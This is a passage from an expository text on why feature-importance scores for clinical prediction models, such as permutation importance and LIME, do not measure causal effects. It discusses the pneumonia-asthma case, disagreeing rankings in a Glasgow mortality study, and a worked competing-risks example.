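In this example, asthma does lower the risk of death from pneumonia as long as the hospital responds to asthma with intensive care, which is a mediator. People often cite the case as a correlation mistaken for a cause, which is not quite right. The mistake is to use asthma's total effect for a decision that would take the intensive care away. For that decision, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk under ordinary care, and its records contain no patients with asthma who received ordinary care.

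Permutation importance would not have revealed that the model associated asthma with lower risk. If 10% of patients have asthma, shuffling changes the asthma value in 18% of cases. If each change moves the prediction by 5 percentage points, the score for an accurate model under squared loss is $0.18 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00045$, whether asthma lowers the predicted risk from 10% to 5% or raises it from 5% to 10%. Global Attribution Mapping also discards the sign of the effect. SP-LIME would show the sign if one of the selected explanations gave asthma a weight, and a doctor might then object. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which lets doctors see the contribution of asthma directly and correct it.

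### Importance scores in medical papers

Recent medical papers often describe the scores carefully, though the surrounding text can suggest more than the scores show. In *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023), Jones, Deligianni and colleagues used the health records of about 380,000 people aged 50 or over in the Glasgow area. They trained six models to predict death from any cause and, separately, sudden death, which they defined to include events that patients survived, such as strokes and heart attacks. They computed permutation importance for four of the models and averaged LIME explanations over all the patients for the other two.

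They say they want to know which features have the greatest impact on performance, which is a question about the models. Elsewhere they describe the score as the change in the model's predictions after shuffling, which is a different quantity because it doesn't use the true outcomes. In the introduction, they also hope that predicting sudden death "might offer insights into underlying mechanisms and potential prevention or management strategies", which would require causal knowledge.

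One network's five most important features for predicting death from any cause included prescriptions for laxatives and for wound care, and a full blood count ordered by a general practice. Frail and seriously ill people are probably more likely to need all three, so these features can help predict death even though nobody would expect withholding laxatives or cancelling blood tests to save lives.

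Two networks of the same general type predicted sudden death about equally well, but their feature rankings had none of the top five in common. The overlap between the rankings was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The two rankings therefore cannot both list the causes of sudden death in order.

Jones and colleagues attribute the disagreement to correlated features and warn against shuffling them one at a time. When they replaced the 629 features with 82 groups of related ones, the overlap between these two networks rose to 0.52. Correlation probably explains much of the disagreement, but some of the rise would have occurred even with random groups, because there are fewer ways for two networks to differ on 82 items than on 629. Grouping also doesn't make the scores a measure of causal effects. A group of tests for liver damage may reliably predict death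 in every model without showing which treatment would prevent it.

Sierra and colleagues, who compared models of patients' survival, likewise define permutation importance as a change in predictive performance. They add that choosing features for clinical decisions would require medical knowledge. But they introduce explanation methods by saying that machine learning models do not directly estimate the features' effects, and a hurried reader could take the scores as a substitute for such estimates.

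Their subject adds a further complication, since a patient who dies of one disease can no longer die of another. They describe a hypothetical cancer therapy that does nothing against cancer but increases deaths from heart disease. Suppose patients die of cancer at a constant rate of 0.1 per year and of heart disease at 0.05 per year. Over ten years, 52% will die of cancer. If the therapy raises the rate for heart disease to 0.2, only 32% will die of cancer, because many more die of heart disease first. A model of cancer deaths would correctly use the therapy as a feature, and in a randomised trial the fall from 52% to 32% would be a causal effect. A doctor who saw only the therapy's high importance for cancer deaths could wrongly conclude that it works against cancer.
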